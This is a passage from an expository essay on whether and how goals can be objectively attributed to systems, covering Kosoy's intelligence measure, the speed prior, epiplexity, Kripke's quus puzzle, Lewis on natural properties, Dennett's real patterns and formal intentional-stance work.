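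Two different goals might still give the same policy a high g. Kosoy conjectured that they would then have to be nearly equivalent in practice. Formally, the conjecture is that for any goal U with finite complexity, any beliefs ζ at a finite divergence from the universal prior, and any small margin ε, there is a finite threshold for the intelligence measure g. If a policy's g reaches that threshold both for U and ζ and for some other goal U′ and beliefs ζ′, then a system that pursues U′ perfectly under ζ′ would get within ε of the highest possible expected value of U.

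Kosoy considered this especially important because it opposes Armstrong's thesis that one can't deduce preferences from behavior alone. A critic replied that the conjecture wouldn't identify U, because two different goals can have the same optimal policy. Kosoy answered that the aim is to produce behavior that serves the unknown goal, which may not require knowing which of two such goals is the true one.

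She also said that the formal statement is probably false, though some other version might work. A system with two unrelated skills seems to show what can go wrong. Suppose it answers letters that ask for either a chess move or the factors of a large number, and it is extremely good at both. Winning at chess and factoring each give it a high g. But a system whose only goal was factoring could answer the chess letters with any moves at all and still achieve that goal perfectly, so it would be useless to someone who wanted to win at chess.

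The goal of doing both would probably give an even higher g, because a policy that matches both skills has to include both. Comparing only the goals that give a policy its highest score might therefore help.

### The speed prior

Computing time also matters when an observer compares agents with devices. Under Solomonoff's prior, a device needs only a bounded number of extra bits to imitate any agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest that the speed prior, which Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 2002, would greatly weaken this result.

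Schmidhuber imagines running all programs in phases. In phase i, a program of length ℓ gets 2^(i−ℓ) steps, so every program's time doubles with each phase, and shorter programs get more time. Phase i has weight 2^(−i), and within a phase each program that has produced the output has weight 2^(−ℓ). Multiplying these weights and summing over the phases gives a program that needs t steps a total weight of about 2^(1−2ℓ)/t. Doubling a program's running time therefore halves its weight, and adding one bit to its length divides its weight by four.

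In practice, the computation has to stop after finitely many steps. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) limits the running time to a polynomial and notes that no finite limit guarantees that the result converges to the full speed prior.

If the observer uses this prior for devices, she also has to consider the computation that agents require. To find an agent's best actions, she solves the Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what can follow. This can take a great deal of calculation, but she doesn't count it against the agent hypothesis. Orseau and colleagues point out that if any device can also be represented as an agent, everything may then look like an agent, because the prior penalizes computation only for devices.

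Suppose that a simple wall-following device has a 100-bit program that runs for about a million (2²⁰) steps. Its weight under the speed prior is 2⁻²¹⁹. If a goal that produces the same behavior takes ten more bits to describe than the program, and the prior for goals depends only on length, the goal's weight is 2⁻¹¹⁰. The observer would then conclude, with odds of 2¹⁰⁹ to 1, that the wall-follower is an agent.

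Orseau and colleagues propose penalizing agents to compensate, for example by giving a goal of length ℓ the weight 2 to the power −2ℓ. The copying goal then has a weight of 2⁻²²⁰, and the device is twice as probable. But this penalty depends on the goal's length, not on how much of the agent's computation goes uncounted. If the device's program needed 2⁴⁰ steps, its weight would be 2⁻²³⁹, and the observer would again conclude that the device is an agent, with odds of about 500,000 to 1.

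Kosoy's bounded measure avoids this imbalance because C(U) includes the computation needed to evaluate the goal. Evaluating a goal that copies the device's behavior requires running the device's program to determine what to reward, so if the program is slow, the goal is slow to evaluate.

### When the observer's computing is limited

So far, the computing has been part of describing the system, but the observer also has limited time, which affects what she can find in data. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) consider only programs that can generate data and calculate the probability of data within a time limit T, and choose the one that gives the shortest two-part code. They call the length of this program epiplexity and the expected length of the data given the program time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures how much structure the observer can find in the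 data, and time-bounded entropy measures how much looks random to her.

A pseudorandom generator shows why the time limit matters. Suppose it stretches a random 100-bit seed into 10,000 digits. The digits have low Kolmogorov complexity, because the generator and the seed together form a short program. But an observer who can't search through the seeds finds the digits unpredictable. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for a secure generator, time-bounded entropy is close to its maximum while epiplexity is close to constant.

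More computation can also make the best description shorter. Finzi and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the state of a row of cells after 64 steps of a simple rule. With small computing budgets, networks that predicted the final state directly did best. As the budget grew, these networks learned more of the moving patterns that the rule produces, and epiplexity increased. Past a certain budget, networks that worked through the intermediate states did better, and the measured epiplexity fell abruptly, probably because these networks had learned the short rule itself and could apply it repeatedly.

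Like that short rule, goals are brief to state but can take a lot of calculation to use. Finzi and colleagues note that the rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, and that a short program could play perfectly by searching through all continuations. The search time grows exponentially with the size of the board, whereas AlphaZero's network plays within a practical time limit but has tens of millions of parameters. An observer who can't search deeply enough to predict a strong player's moves has to learn the player's habits one by one. With enough time to search, she could replace much of her list of habits with the assumption that the player wants to win.

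V-entropy, an earlier measure that Xu and colleagues proposed in 2020, is the shortest expected code length that any model in a permitted family can achieve. Finzi and colleagues object that it limits the time for using a model but not the time for finding one, and that it measures only what remains unpredictable. For a goal, V-entropy would correspond to the deviation term and leave out the length of the goal.

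Finzi and colleagues use epiplexity to compare training data, and *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies it to markets, where an investor has to discover regularities with limited computation. The paper notes that if a learner is given the code of a market simulator, the epiplexity of the simulated price paths can collapse, because the learner no longer has to discover how they arise. Applying the measure to goals would likewise require deciding what the observer already has. If she has a fast planner, a player's moves contain little structure beyond the goal of winning. If she has to build the planner, its length and running time become part of her description of the player.

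## The reply that some rules and goals are objectively more natural

Every measure so far depends on a language in which ordinary goals are short to state, and an observer who can invent the language can make any goal short. Some philosophers deny that the observer is free to use any language she likes. They think that things fall into objective kinds, that ordinary goals concern these kinds while contrived goals cut across them, and that this difference partly determines what a creature wants. The argument developed in response to a puzzle about arithmetic.

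### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke presented the puzzle in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), as an argument he found in reading Wittgenstein. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, gives the standard case. A person has so far added only numbers smaller than 57, and now has to work out 68 + 57. She answers 125. A skeptic asks what makes her so sure that by "plus" she used to mean addition and not quus, or quaddition, which Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, writes as

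x ⊕ y = x + y if both x and y are less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

All her past answers fit both functions. If she meant quus, she should now answer 5. She can't reply that she had already decided the answer to this sum, because she had never seen it before. Reciting a general rule for adding doesn't help either, since the skeptic can reinterpret the words of the rule in the same way.

She might also appeal to what she would do. If she would have answered 125 all along, her policy fits addition, not just her record. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* lists three difficulties for this view. Nobody has a disposition to add numbers too long to read in a lifetime (finitude), people make regular mistakes (systematic error), and what someone would answer isn't always what she ought to answer (normativity). If she always forgets to carry, her policy exactly fits some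 faulty function, so she could mean addition and make mistakes or mean the faulty function and compute it correctly. This is the choice between planner and goal that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

The skeptic concludes that no fact about her makes it true that she meant addition. This is a stronger claim than saying she can't find out which function she meant.

### Simplicity as evidence and simplicity as the fact

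One could object that addition is the simpler hypothesis, because quus needs a special clause. *The paradox and the solution* (2020), a handout for a course on the philosophy of language, explains Kripke's answer with the example of electrons. Physicists can't observe electrons directly, so they choose the hypothesis that explains the evidence most simply. A higher being who could see the electrons would not need to rely on simplicity. Simplicity helps physicists because there is a fact for them to discover. The skeptic claims that even a complete view of the woman's mind would reveal no such fact about what she means by "plus", so simplicity can't help anyone discover it.

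This is a good answer to people who treat simplicity as evidence. A Bayesian with a simplicity prior divides her belief among hypotheses about which goal the system has, and if the system has no goal, all of them are false. An instrumentalist, who uses hypotheses only as tools, can still prefer simple ones, but the handout points out that his position is then close to the skeptic's.

Kripke's answer does not defeat the view that meaning addition consists in being in states that addition fits more simply than any other function does. On this view, the simplicity ranking is part of the fact about what someone means, which the skeptic said did not exist. The ranking isn't evidence of some further fact, just as a road's length isn't evidence of some further property that makes it the shortest road between two towns. The higher being could therefore discover what the woman means by taking everything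 she has done and would do, finding the functions that fit, and measuring their simplicity.

However, the view needs a fact about which function is simplest. If simplicity depends on a language and nothing determines which language to use, the skeptic can ask the same question about the language.

### Why length cannot choose the vocabulary

Nelson Goodman's word "grue" illustrates this problem. A thing is grue if it is green and first examined before 2100, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. But the two claims differ on the color of emeralds first examined after 2100.

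In English, "grue" has a longer definition than "green". A thing is bleen if it is blue and first examined before 2100, or green and not examined before then. In a language whose basic color words are "grue" and "bleen", "green" means "grue and first examined before 2100, or bleen and not examined before then", which has the same form and length as the English definition of "grue".

The same is possible for quus. Take a companion function that gives 5 when both numbers are less than 57 and their sum otherwise. Someone who starts with quus and this companion has to define addition with a special clause, as "quus when both numbers are less than 57, and the companion otherwise".

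Harman (1988), in *The Simplest Hypothesis*, considers four data points where X is 1, 3, 4 and 9 and Y is 2, 6, 8 and 18. The obvious hypothesis is Y = 2X, but Y = 2X + (X − 1)(X − 3)(X − 4)(X − 9) also fits, because the added product is zero at all four points. When X is 2, the first formula gives 4 and the second gives −10. The second formula looks more complicated, but Harman observes that new notation can make any hypothesis short, and if G(X) stands for the whole expression, this one becomes Y = G(X).

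The invariance theorem helps little here. It limits how much two languages can disagree about the length of a description to the length of a translation between them. Translating between English and the grue language takes only two short definitions, but the difference in length between "green" and "grue" is no larger than that, so the two languages can still disagree about which is simpler.

Goodman preferred words with a record of use in successful predictions, which makes the right vocabulary depend on human history. The philosopher David Lewis looked for a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's habits.

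### Natural properties

*New Work for a Theory of Universals* (Lewis 1983) counts any class of actual or merely possible things as a property, however miscellaneous the class. Any two things therefore share infinitely many properties, whether they are perfect duplicates or completely unlike each other, and being grue is as much a property as being green. Lewis therefore adds that a small minority of properties are natural. Things that share a natural property really resemble each other, and natural properties are the ones relevant to what things can cause. "Natural" here is the opposite of "arbitrary" or "gerrymandered", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* explains, and has nothing to do with whether people made the thing.

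Naturalness comes in degrees. Lewis is a physicalist, so the most natural properties for him are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), he ranks the classes of silver, metal, green and grue things in descending order of naturalness. Even the class of grue things ranks far above most classes, which are utterly miscellaneous. Chains of definitions connect less natural properties to the most natural ones, and a property with a longer chain ranks lower. J. Robert G. Williams states the rule exactly in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*: a property's degree of naturalness is the minimal length of its definition in perfectly natural terms.

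This is a description length with the reference language already chosen. The language's basic predicates name all and only the perfectly natural properties. Green has a fairly long definition in this language, but grue has a longer one, because its definition has to mention green, blue and a date. Grue would have the same rank even if people who grew up saying "grue" found it the easier word.

Lewis makes a similar move in his theory of the laws of nature, and he draws the comparison himself. In that theory, the laws are the regularities in whichever system of truths best combines simplicity with strength. Without a fixed vocabulary, we could invent a predicate F that applies to all and only the things in worlds exactly like ours. "Everything is F" would then be a very short system that implies every truth. The behavior-copying goal similarly accounts for everything a system does, but it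 isn't short. Lewis excludes "Everything is F" by requiring that the predicates name perfectly natural properties. Some philosophers have tried to keep his theory of laws without this requirement, and Sider's *Accept No Substitutes* (2025) argues against them.

*Putnam's Paradox* also answers the skeptic who asks what fixes the meaning of "natural". Hilary Putnam had argued that almost any consistent theory comes out true under some assignment of things to its words. If someone adds the sentence "our words refer to natural properties", Putnam can reinterpret that sentence too. Lewis replies that a correct interpretation has to assign natural properties, whatever anyone believes or stipulates about them, so making a sentence about naturalness true isn't enough. Putnam called the idea "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". The reply is sound if naturalness exists, but it gives skeptics no reason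 to believe that it does.

### What a person wants

Lewis thinks it is better to begin with thoughts than with words, and his account of thoughts covers desires directly. In a simplified model, an interpretation of a person consists of two functions, C and V. C gives each possible world a probability and represents how she forms beliefs from evidence. V gives each world a value and represents what she fundamentally wants. The interpretation fits if, whatever evidence she receives, she does something with the highest expected value according to C and V.

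Many different assignments of probabilities and values to worlds can fit an agent's evidence and behavior equally well. Two worlds are equivalent if the agent receives the same evidence and behaves the same way in both. Lewis shows that swapping the probabilities and values of equivalent worlds doesn't change the fit.

For example, suppose a woman posts a letter to her sister and will never learn what happened to it. On the ordinary interpretation, she gives a probability of 0.9 to its arriving, which she values at 10, and 0.1 to its burning on the way, which she values at 0. The expected value of posting it is 9. If keeping it is worth 5 to her, she posts it. If we swap the probabilities and values of the two outcomes, she thinks the letter will probably burn and wants it to. The expected value of posting it is still 9, so she still posts it.

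In Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, the observer doesn't know the planner. Lewis assumes that the planner always maximizes expected value, but the goal is still undetermined, because a strange desire can be paired with a strange belief.

To remove the ambiguity, Lewis adds principles of charity, which favor attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who has lived that person's life. Charity favors a basic desire for long life over a desire for long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case for a life that lasts an even number of weeks. Behavior does not settle which of these desires a person has. Suppose a woman learns that she was born on a Monday and goes on eating well. An interpreter who favors the odd desire can add that she thinks eating well makes an even number of weeks more likely, and she will not live to learn the final count. The odd desire still fits her behavior,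 but charity disfavors it because it is less "eligible", Lewis's term for less suitable as the content of an attitude because it is less natural.

Lewis treats quus in the same way. Addition isn't perfectly natural, but quadding is "worse by a disjunction", so if a person's states fit both, she intends to add. She can still intend to quadd. Lewis imagines someone who explicitly decides to take up quaddition to tease the philosophers. Addition then fits her states less well, which can outweigh its greater naturalness.

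According to Lewis, having a certain content just is being assigned that content by the interpretation that scores best, and naturalness is part of the score. He thinks it would be a misunderstanding to take this as a psychological discovery that people mostly want natural things, or as advice to assume so without evidence. Kripke's answer to the simplicity reply does not refute this kind of view.

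Naturalness penalizes goals with arbitrary exceptions, but it doesn't distinguish a goal from its opposite. A desire for the letter to burn is about as natural as a desire for it to arrive, so the rest of charity has to exclude it. The same is true of the chess player who supposedly wants to lose and chooses his moves perversely. Losing is as natural a goal as winning, and wanting nothing at all is hardly less natural than either. To tell such goals apart, Lewis needs assumptions about what it is reasonable to want and believe, which resemble the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann ask for.

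### Whether Lewis held this view about words

Later philosophers called the version about language "reference magnetism", because natural properties seem to attract our words. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Against Magnetism* (2013), argues that there is no evidence Lewis ever endorsed it, and that Lewis's actual account of language gives good reasons to reject it. In that account, conventions among speakers determine when whole sentences are true, and single words mean whatever a good systematic theory assigns to them to produce those results. In *Lewis on magnetism*, a reply to Janssen-Lauret and MacBride, Schwarz asks why word meanings should have to be objectively natural, rather than simple for linguists to work with. Brian Weatherson also argues against the orthodox reading, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*. He observes that most of Lewis's philosophy was in place before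 Lewis introduced natural properties in 1983, and that much of their role is in metaphysics.

Lewis's text gives this reading some support. Early in *Putnam's Paradox* he says he is adopting Putnam's focus on language, although he would rather start with attitudes. But he also says there that he is inclined to favor eligibility as the constraint on reference, which is hard to read as just a concession to Putnam.

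The dispute matters less for goals than for the meanings of words. Schwarz accepts that Lewis gave naturalness a role in determining the contents of thought, and the passages about long life and quaddition concern desires and intentions. An account of goals can therefore use those passages without settling how the word "cat" comes to refer to cats.

### Whether naturalness can guide anyone

In *Why Lewis' Appeal to Natural Properties Fails to Kripke's Rule-Following Paradox* (2015), Carla Merino-Rajme argues that natural properties don't solve Kripke's puzzle, because Lewis answers a different problem from the one Kripke had in mind. Some philosophers read Kripke as requiring that whatever makes it true that a woman means addition must also guide her when she calculates, and justify the answer 125 from her own point of view. The naturalness of addition doesn't seem to do this. It is a fact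 about functions that she may never have thought about, and she could be certain of her answer without it.

A defender of Lewis can say that the woman's own states guide her, while naturalness only helps determine what those states are about. Whether this is enough depends on how much a person must grasp to follow a rule, which Lewis's principles of interpretation don't settle. The objection has less force against someone who attributes goals from outside, because an observer can ask whether a cat wants the bird without looking for something the cat could cite to justify crouching.

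### How to measure the length of a definition

Building a language from perfectly natural properties requires deciding how to combine them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Natural Properties* points out that this decision may make a significant difference to the ranking.

Logical connectives are the simplest case. If "and", "or" and "not" are all basic, "A or B" and "A and B" each use one connective. If the language lacks "or", "A or B" becomes "not (not A and not B)", which uses four. If it lacks "and" instead, "A and B" uses four. Suppose that A is having food and B is having shelter. A creature that wants both then has a simpler goal than one that would settle for either if the language lacks "or", but a more complex goal if it lacks "and". Quaddition is longer than addition in any language where its shortest definition contains the definition of addition. When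 neither goal's definition contains the other's, the order can change with the language.

Some logical connectives may also be more natural than others, but while physicists can discover mass and charge by experiment, it is hard to see what experiment would favor "or" over "and". The metaphysics therefore fixes the vocabulary for things in the world, but whoever measures simplicity must still choose the connectives in the reference language.

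Lewis uses naturalness to explain resemblance, causal powers and laws as well as the contents of thought. In *Naturalness*, Dorr and Hawthorne ask whether a single ranking of properties can serve all these purposes, and it is not obvious that one can. If the best ranking for physics differs from the best one for desires, a ranking's success in physics is no evidence that it is the right measure for goals.

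### Cats are a long way from quarks

Nearly everything people and animals want is far removed from fundamental physics. Lewis concedes that definitions of cats, pencils and puddles in terms of physics are long, though he thinks definitions of utterly miscellaneous classes would be much longer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sider is optimistic that the properties we care about have finite definitions at all.

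Suppose that the shortest definition of "cat" in physical terms takes a million bits. Wanting a healthy cat is still simpler to define than wanting a cat that is healthy except on Mondays, because both definitions include the million bits and the second also includes the exception. Williams's work on eligibility discusses permuted interpretations, which reassign what words refer to by systematically exchanging one thing for another. Their definitions are also longer, because each adds a clause for the exchange to the original definition.

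The problem is with rival goals that don't mention cats. A goal about total energy or entropy might take a hundred bits to state in the language of physics, nearly a million fewer than the cat goal, though it would predict a cat owner's behavior very badly. If fit is also measured in bits, and the cat goal rules out nine tenths of the owner's options each time she acts, it saves 3.3 bits per action and needs about 300,000 actions to make up the difference. Lewis can answer this, because the states he interprets have roles in circumstances that never arise as well as in those that do. The cat goal can therefore be scored on everything the owner might do, and 300,000 actions are a small part of that. An observer who has seen only a week of her behavior would still find the entropy goal scoring better, and would have to treat this as a fault in the evidence.

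Lewis himself replies that the correct interpretation has the best balance of fit and naturalness, so it doesn't have to contain the most natural properties available. This explains how people could have words for cats long before they had words for quarks, but it relies on poor fit to eliminate every rival with a shorter definition. Williams has argued that some rival interpretations are not distortions of the ordinary one, so the extra length that a distortion adds may not exclude them.

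Williams discusses several ways to revise the account. One, macronaturalism, allows properties above the level of physics to be natural in their own right. If being a cat were one of them, the million bits would no longer be needed. But this makes the list of basic properties longer, and someone must decide which properties belong on it. Another option, comparative naturalism, treats "more natural than" as basic instead of deriving it from the length of definitions. This avoids the long chains and the problem of connectives, but it gives up the count of bits that made the ranking look like a measurement.

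Parochial eligibility is the revision that departs furthest from Lewis's metaphysics, because it ties eligibility to a more local standard than the structure of the world. If the standard is the set of concepts that human interpreters already have, "cat" is short and "grue" is long, which is the desired result. But creatures with other concepts would measure the same behavior and attribute different goals, and neither side would be mistaken. Orseau and colleagues already accept that agency is relative to the observer, but for Lewis such relativity would defeat the purpose of introducing natural properties.

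### How much fit a simpler goal is worth

Even a perfect ranking of goals by naturalness would leave open how much misfit to accept in return for a more natural goal. Lewis calls this trade-off vague and expects moderate indeterminacy to remain. He mentions W. V. Quine's example of rabbits, undetached rabbit parts and temporal stages of rabbits, which seem almost equally eligible as the meaning of one word.

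The choice matters more when we have to tell a mistake from a preference. For the system that departs from its simple goal five times in 100 steps, a two-part code gave a tie between recording the departures as mistakes and building them into the goal, because it weighs goal bits and error bits equally. Lewis doesn't have to weigh them equally, and changing the weights leaves the naturalness ranking the same. If each goal bit counts double, the departures add 82.4 bits as part of the goal but only 41.7 as mistakes, so the system has an ordinary goal and makes mistakes. If each goal bit counts half, building the departures into the goal adds about 21.4 bits, which is less than recording them as mistakes, so the system wants exactly what it does.

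## The view that several goal attributions can be equally good

Lewis expected the trade-off between fit and naturalness to leave moderate indeterminacy. Dennett allows for much more. In *Real Patterns* he argues that two interpreters could attribute quite different beliefs and desires to the same person, and even make different predictions about her, with no further fact making either one right. One interpreter might accept a simple pattern with many errors, and the other a complicated pattern with few. They would disagree about which parts of her behavior were pattern and which noise, and each would choose on practical grounds.

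Suppose a dog's owner and her neighbor both know which of four parts of a garden the dog was in at each of 100 moments. The neighbor says that the dog wants to get out, which takes seven bits to state and gives the wrong place 20 times. The owner says that it wants to catch the foxes that visit certain corners at certain hours, which takes 73 bits and gives the wrong place five times. Adding the deviation term used earlier for a constant error rate brings the neighbor's description to 114.2 bits and the owner's to 113.7. Both are far shorter than the 200-bit literal record, so by Dennett's compression test both people have found a real pattern. Yet at least 15 moments count as noise under one description but not under the other.

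A longer record would break this tie. If the error rates stayed the same, the owner's description would gain about two thirds of a bit with each further observation. But the neighbor may only want to know whether to shut the gate, and she can apply her hypothesis quickly without knowing anything about foxes. A count of bits leaves out how long a prediction takes to work out and how much a wrong one matters, both of which vary between observers. Two attributions would remain tied however much data was added only if they were about equally accurate and made their errors in different places. That is possible, though a natural example is hard to find.

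This view still rules out some attributions. If a dog never goes near a pond, saying that it wants to be by the pond doesn't shorten anyone's description of its behavior. In one of Dennett's examples, expert chess players take in a position from a real game at once, but they are much worse at recalling the same pieces placed at random. Creatures with other senses or interests might easily perceive patterns that we miss. So observers differ in which patterns they find and use, but they do not create the patterns.

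Dennett compares beliefs to centers of gravity, which are abstract points that help to describe real forces. One could define other points just as exactly, such as the center of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, but that point is not useful. If goals are like this too, a goal is worth attributing because it is useful, and people with different purposes can reasonably attribute different goals to the same system.

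### Attributing a world along with the goal

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) give pluralism a mathematical form in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They assume a theorist knows a system's whole policy and asks which combinations of goals and beliefs would make that policy rational. There are usually many such combinations, which they count as a strength of their approach.

Their central concept is the teleo-environment, an imagined world in which the system acts. This world receives the system's actions and returns sensor readings. At every step it also produces a signal, success or no success, which the system can't observe. The attributed goal is to achieve success at least once, and the attributed belief is that the world works this way. A teleo-environment is a permissible attribution if no policy has a higher probability of success in it than the system's own.

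The imagined world need not resemble the real one. If a mouse always turns left, a theorist can say that it wants cheese and believes the cheese is on the left, even if the maze contains no cheese. Goals are also hard to separate from beliefs. Only eventual success counts, so a mouse that dawdles does as well as one that runs straight to the cheese. To explain why a mouse hurries, a theorist has to attribute a suitable belief to it, such as that the cheese has a small chance of disappearing at every step.

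Every policy has at least one permissible attribution. In a world where success never happens, which *Formalising the intentional stance 2* calls the doom environment, all policies do equally badly, so all are optimal. An attribution that uses this environment is as uninformative as one that uses the zero reward, which also makes every policy optimal.

A teleo-environment specifies a policy if that policy is the only optimal one. McGregor and colleagues prove that every deterministic policy is specified by some teleo-environment, and that no random policy is. A random policy can't be the only optimal one because its probability of success is an average of the probabilities for deterministic policies. For example, if a system tosses a coin to decide whether to go left or right first, its chance of success lies between the chances for always going left first and always going right first, so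 at least one of those policies does at least as well as tossing the coin.

For a deterministic policy π, one can construct a testing environment with random sensor readings. Each step brings success with probability 3/4 as long as the system does what π would do. After the first departure, success is impossible. A system that follows π is certain to succeed eventually. One that follows π twice and then departs on its third move succeeds only if one of the first three steps brings success, so it fails with probability (1/4)³, or 1/64. Any other policy also has some chance of failing.

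Under this attribution, a thermostat believes that temperature readings are random whatever the heating does, and that it can no longer succeed once it departs from its policy. The attributed goal is to behave as the thermostat already does, and the attributed beliefs fit that goal. Many other teleo-environments may specify the same policy, and McGregor and colleagues point out that these can be very different in character. By contrast, in the classical theorems that represent a person's preferences by a utility function, the possible representations differ only by fairly simple transformations.

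They describe their theorem as, in a sense, a "no-go theorem" for recognizing agents by some special feature of their behavior, and they say the Bayesian comparison of agents with devices is one approach that has to overcome this challenge. The theorem shows that being optimal for some goal is not such a feature, but it doesn't rule out a comparison that gives attributions different prior weights. The testing environment has to contain the policy it tests, so if the policy is complicated, an attribution that uses this environment takes many bits to state and has a low prior.

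The result also changes if the theorist assumes that the system has limited abilities. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* adapts a puzzle about an absent-minded driver on a motorway with endless identical exits. He wants to take the second exit, but he has no memory, so he can't tell whether he has already passed one. If he always turns, he takes the first exit, and if he never turns, he misses them all. If he turns with probability p at each exit, he takes the second with probability p(1 − p), which has a maximum of 1/4 at p = 1/2. Tossing a fair coin at each exit is the only optimal policy for a driver without memory. A theorist who assumes that he has no memory can therefore specify his random behavior by a goal, but she can't if she compares him with every possible policy.

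### Keeping an attribution over time

A theorist who attributes a goal to a system will usually want to keep that attribution as the system acts and learns. This is possible, but the beliefs have to change in an unexpected way.

Suppose a system has a 90 percent chance of succeeding on its first step. If it succeeds, it enters room X, where pressing button A would bring a second success. Otherwise it enters room Y, where only button B brings success. It can't tell the rooms apart. By ordinary Bayesian reasoning it is probably in X, but if its goal is to succeed at least once, it should still press B. In X it has already succeeded, so the choice of button only matters in Y. Pressing B raises its probability of succeeding at least once to 1, while pressing A leaves it at 0.9.

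The system acts as if it were sure that it hasn't succeeded yet, although it has no information about this. McGregor and colleagues call the corresponding rule value-laden filtering ("filtering" is the usual term for updating beliefs about something that changes over time). The rule updates the attributed beliefs using the system's action, its sensor reading and the assumption that success has not occurred. McGregor and colleagues prove that if an attribution is permissible at one step, the updated version is permissible at the next.

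The theorist can also avoid the odd assumption by attributing to the system a slightly different model of the world, in which success never happens twice. Every policy has the same overall probability of success under both models, but ordinary Bayesian updating is enough under the second. Behavior therefore does not determine even which rule the system uses to update its beliefs.

If the theorist requires each attribution to follow from the last by such a rule, she can't switch to an unrelated goal at every step just because it fits. She may also have to give up an attribution when the system receives a reading that the attributed world makes impossible, because the rule doesn't specify how to update on it. But every permissible starting attribution has a permissible continuation for each history it allows. The testing environment allows any sensor readings and never makes success certain,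 so no history forces her to give it up. Requiring consistency over time therefore limits how she can change her attribution much more than which one she can start with.

The requirement can exclude an attribution that seems reasonable when a system has limited abilities. For example, once the absent-minded driver has passed the first exit, turning at the next one is best under the updated attribution, but he keeps tossing his coin.

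### Beliefs in the internal states

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* applies a similar requirement to a system's internal states. Biehl and Virgo require that the beliefs attributed to those states change by Bayes' rule and that the outputs be optimal given those beliefs. They use this test instead of comparing how well Dennett's stances predict the system's behavior, as Dennett does.

Their example is a machine whose internal state is a number from 0 to 1. They interpret this number as the probability the machine assigns to a hidden part of the world being in condition 1 rather than condition 2. The machine takes action 1 if its state is below 0.1188; otherwise it takes action 2. Suppose its state is 0. Under this interpretation, it is certain of condition 2, and it takes action 1. In the world the interpretation assumes, this action leaves the two conditions equally likely. The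 machine then receives an input that has a probability of 1/5 in condition 1 and 3/5 in condition 2. By Bayes' rule, the probability of condition 1 is now 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25, and the machine's state does move from 0 to 0.25. If it had moved to 0.9, this interpretation would have failed.

The test requires exact Bayesian updating, which excludes systems that only approximate it. But it doesn't require true beliefs, so the attributed world can be quite unlike the system's real surroundings, as in the work of McGregor and colleagues.

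It doesn't exclude behavior-copying goals either. For any machine whose current state and input determine its next state, a theorist can attribute a model of a world in which the hidden part is an exact copy of the machine's state, inputs are random, and whatever output the machine gives in that state is rewarded. She can then interpret each of the machine's states as certainty that the copy is in the same state. Under this interpretation, the machine always updates its belief correctly and gives the best output.

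### Whether goal-directedness can be measured objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They mainly criticize a measure that Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed in 2024. Under this measure, a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that assuming it optimizes that goal predicts its behavior well. Their technical objections are much weaker than their conceptual ones.

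The technical objections concern cases in which random behavior does as well as optimal behavior. If a maze contains no cheese, a mouse that wanders at random does as well at getting cheese as any other mouse. If a black hole replaces the cheese, every route leads into it. A stone can't move, so it also does as well as it can. Rajcic and Søgaard say that such problems could easily be addressed, and MacDermott and colleagues had already shown that a system scores zero for a goal it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that all behavior then gets the same score. That seems harmless, because a goal that makes every action equally good has no predictive value.

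Their conceptual objections concern which goal the mouse has. It may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, the protein in the cheese or an end to its hunger, and it may want it now or later. The general question is how to distinguish a system that pursues a goal from one that pursues the same goal with an added condition. A further question is what happens if we replace a condition with a similar one, such as cream cheese for cheese, or legal ownership of the cheese for possession of it.

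Further observation can answer many of these questions. For example, an experimenter can offer the mouse the protein separately, or cheese that it can eat only later. Under a two-part code, a condition is worth adding to the goal only if it saves more bits than it takes to state. Suppose it takes four bits to state which of 16 kinds of cheese the mouse wants. When the mouse chooses between mozzarella and one other cheese, "it wants cheese" doesn't predict which it will take, so recording each choice takes one more bit. If the mouse takes the mozzarella every time, "it wants mozzarella" becomes the shorter description after five choices. This rule doesn't favor either of two goals that predict the same behavior everywhere and take equally many bits to state, so the conceptual objection still applies to them.

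Other objections concern the difficulty of measuring goals. When two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and one of them may be bluffing. The calculations also grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. These difficulties don't show that there is nothing to measure, and Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that absence of measurement isn't evidence of absence. Kolmogorov complexity, too, is well defined even though it can't be computed.

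They also doubt that looking inside a system would help, because different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. To test this, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and trained further classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Neither linear nor nonlinear classifiers did better than chance. They infer that networks don't encode goals directly, though they admit the classifiers might have been inadequate. The experiment covered only the raw weights of small networks that sort points into two groups, so it is weak evidence about systems that plan, or about other ways of looking inside a system.

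Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such a measurement shows only how a system relates to the framework used to model it. This is plausible, but calling the result "in the eye of the beholder" is a stronger claim. Two observers who agree on a framework will get the same score for the same mouse, whichever answer they prefer. This is close to what Orseau and colleagues mean when they call agency relative to an observer. Rajcic and Søgaard still accept the measures as useful tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in appropriate settings.

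### Ranking the permissible attributions

Someone who thinks that a system has one correct goal can reply that permissibility is too weak a standard. The doom environment meets it for every system, and a testing environment meets it for every deterministic system, so the fact that many attributions meet it is no evidence that several are equally good. The obvious next step is to rank the permissible attributions by simplicity.

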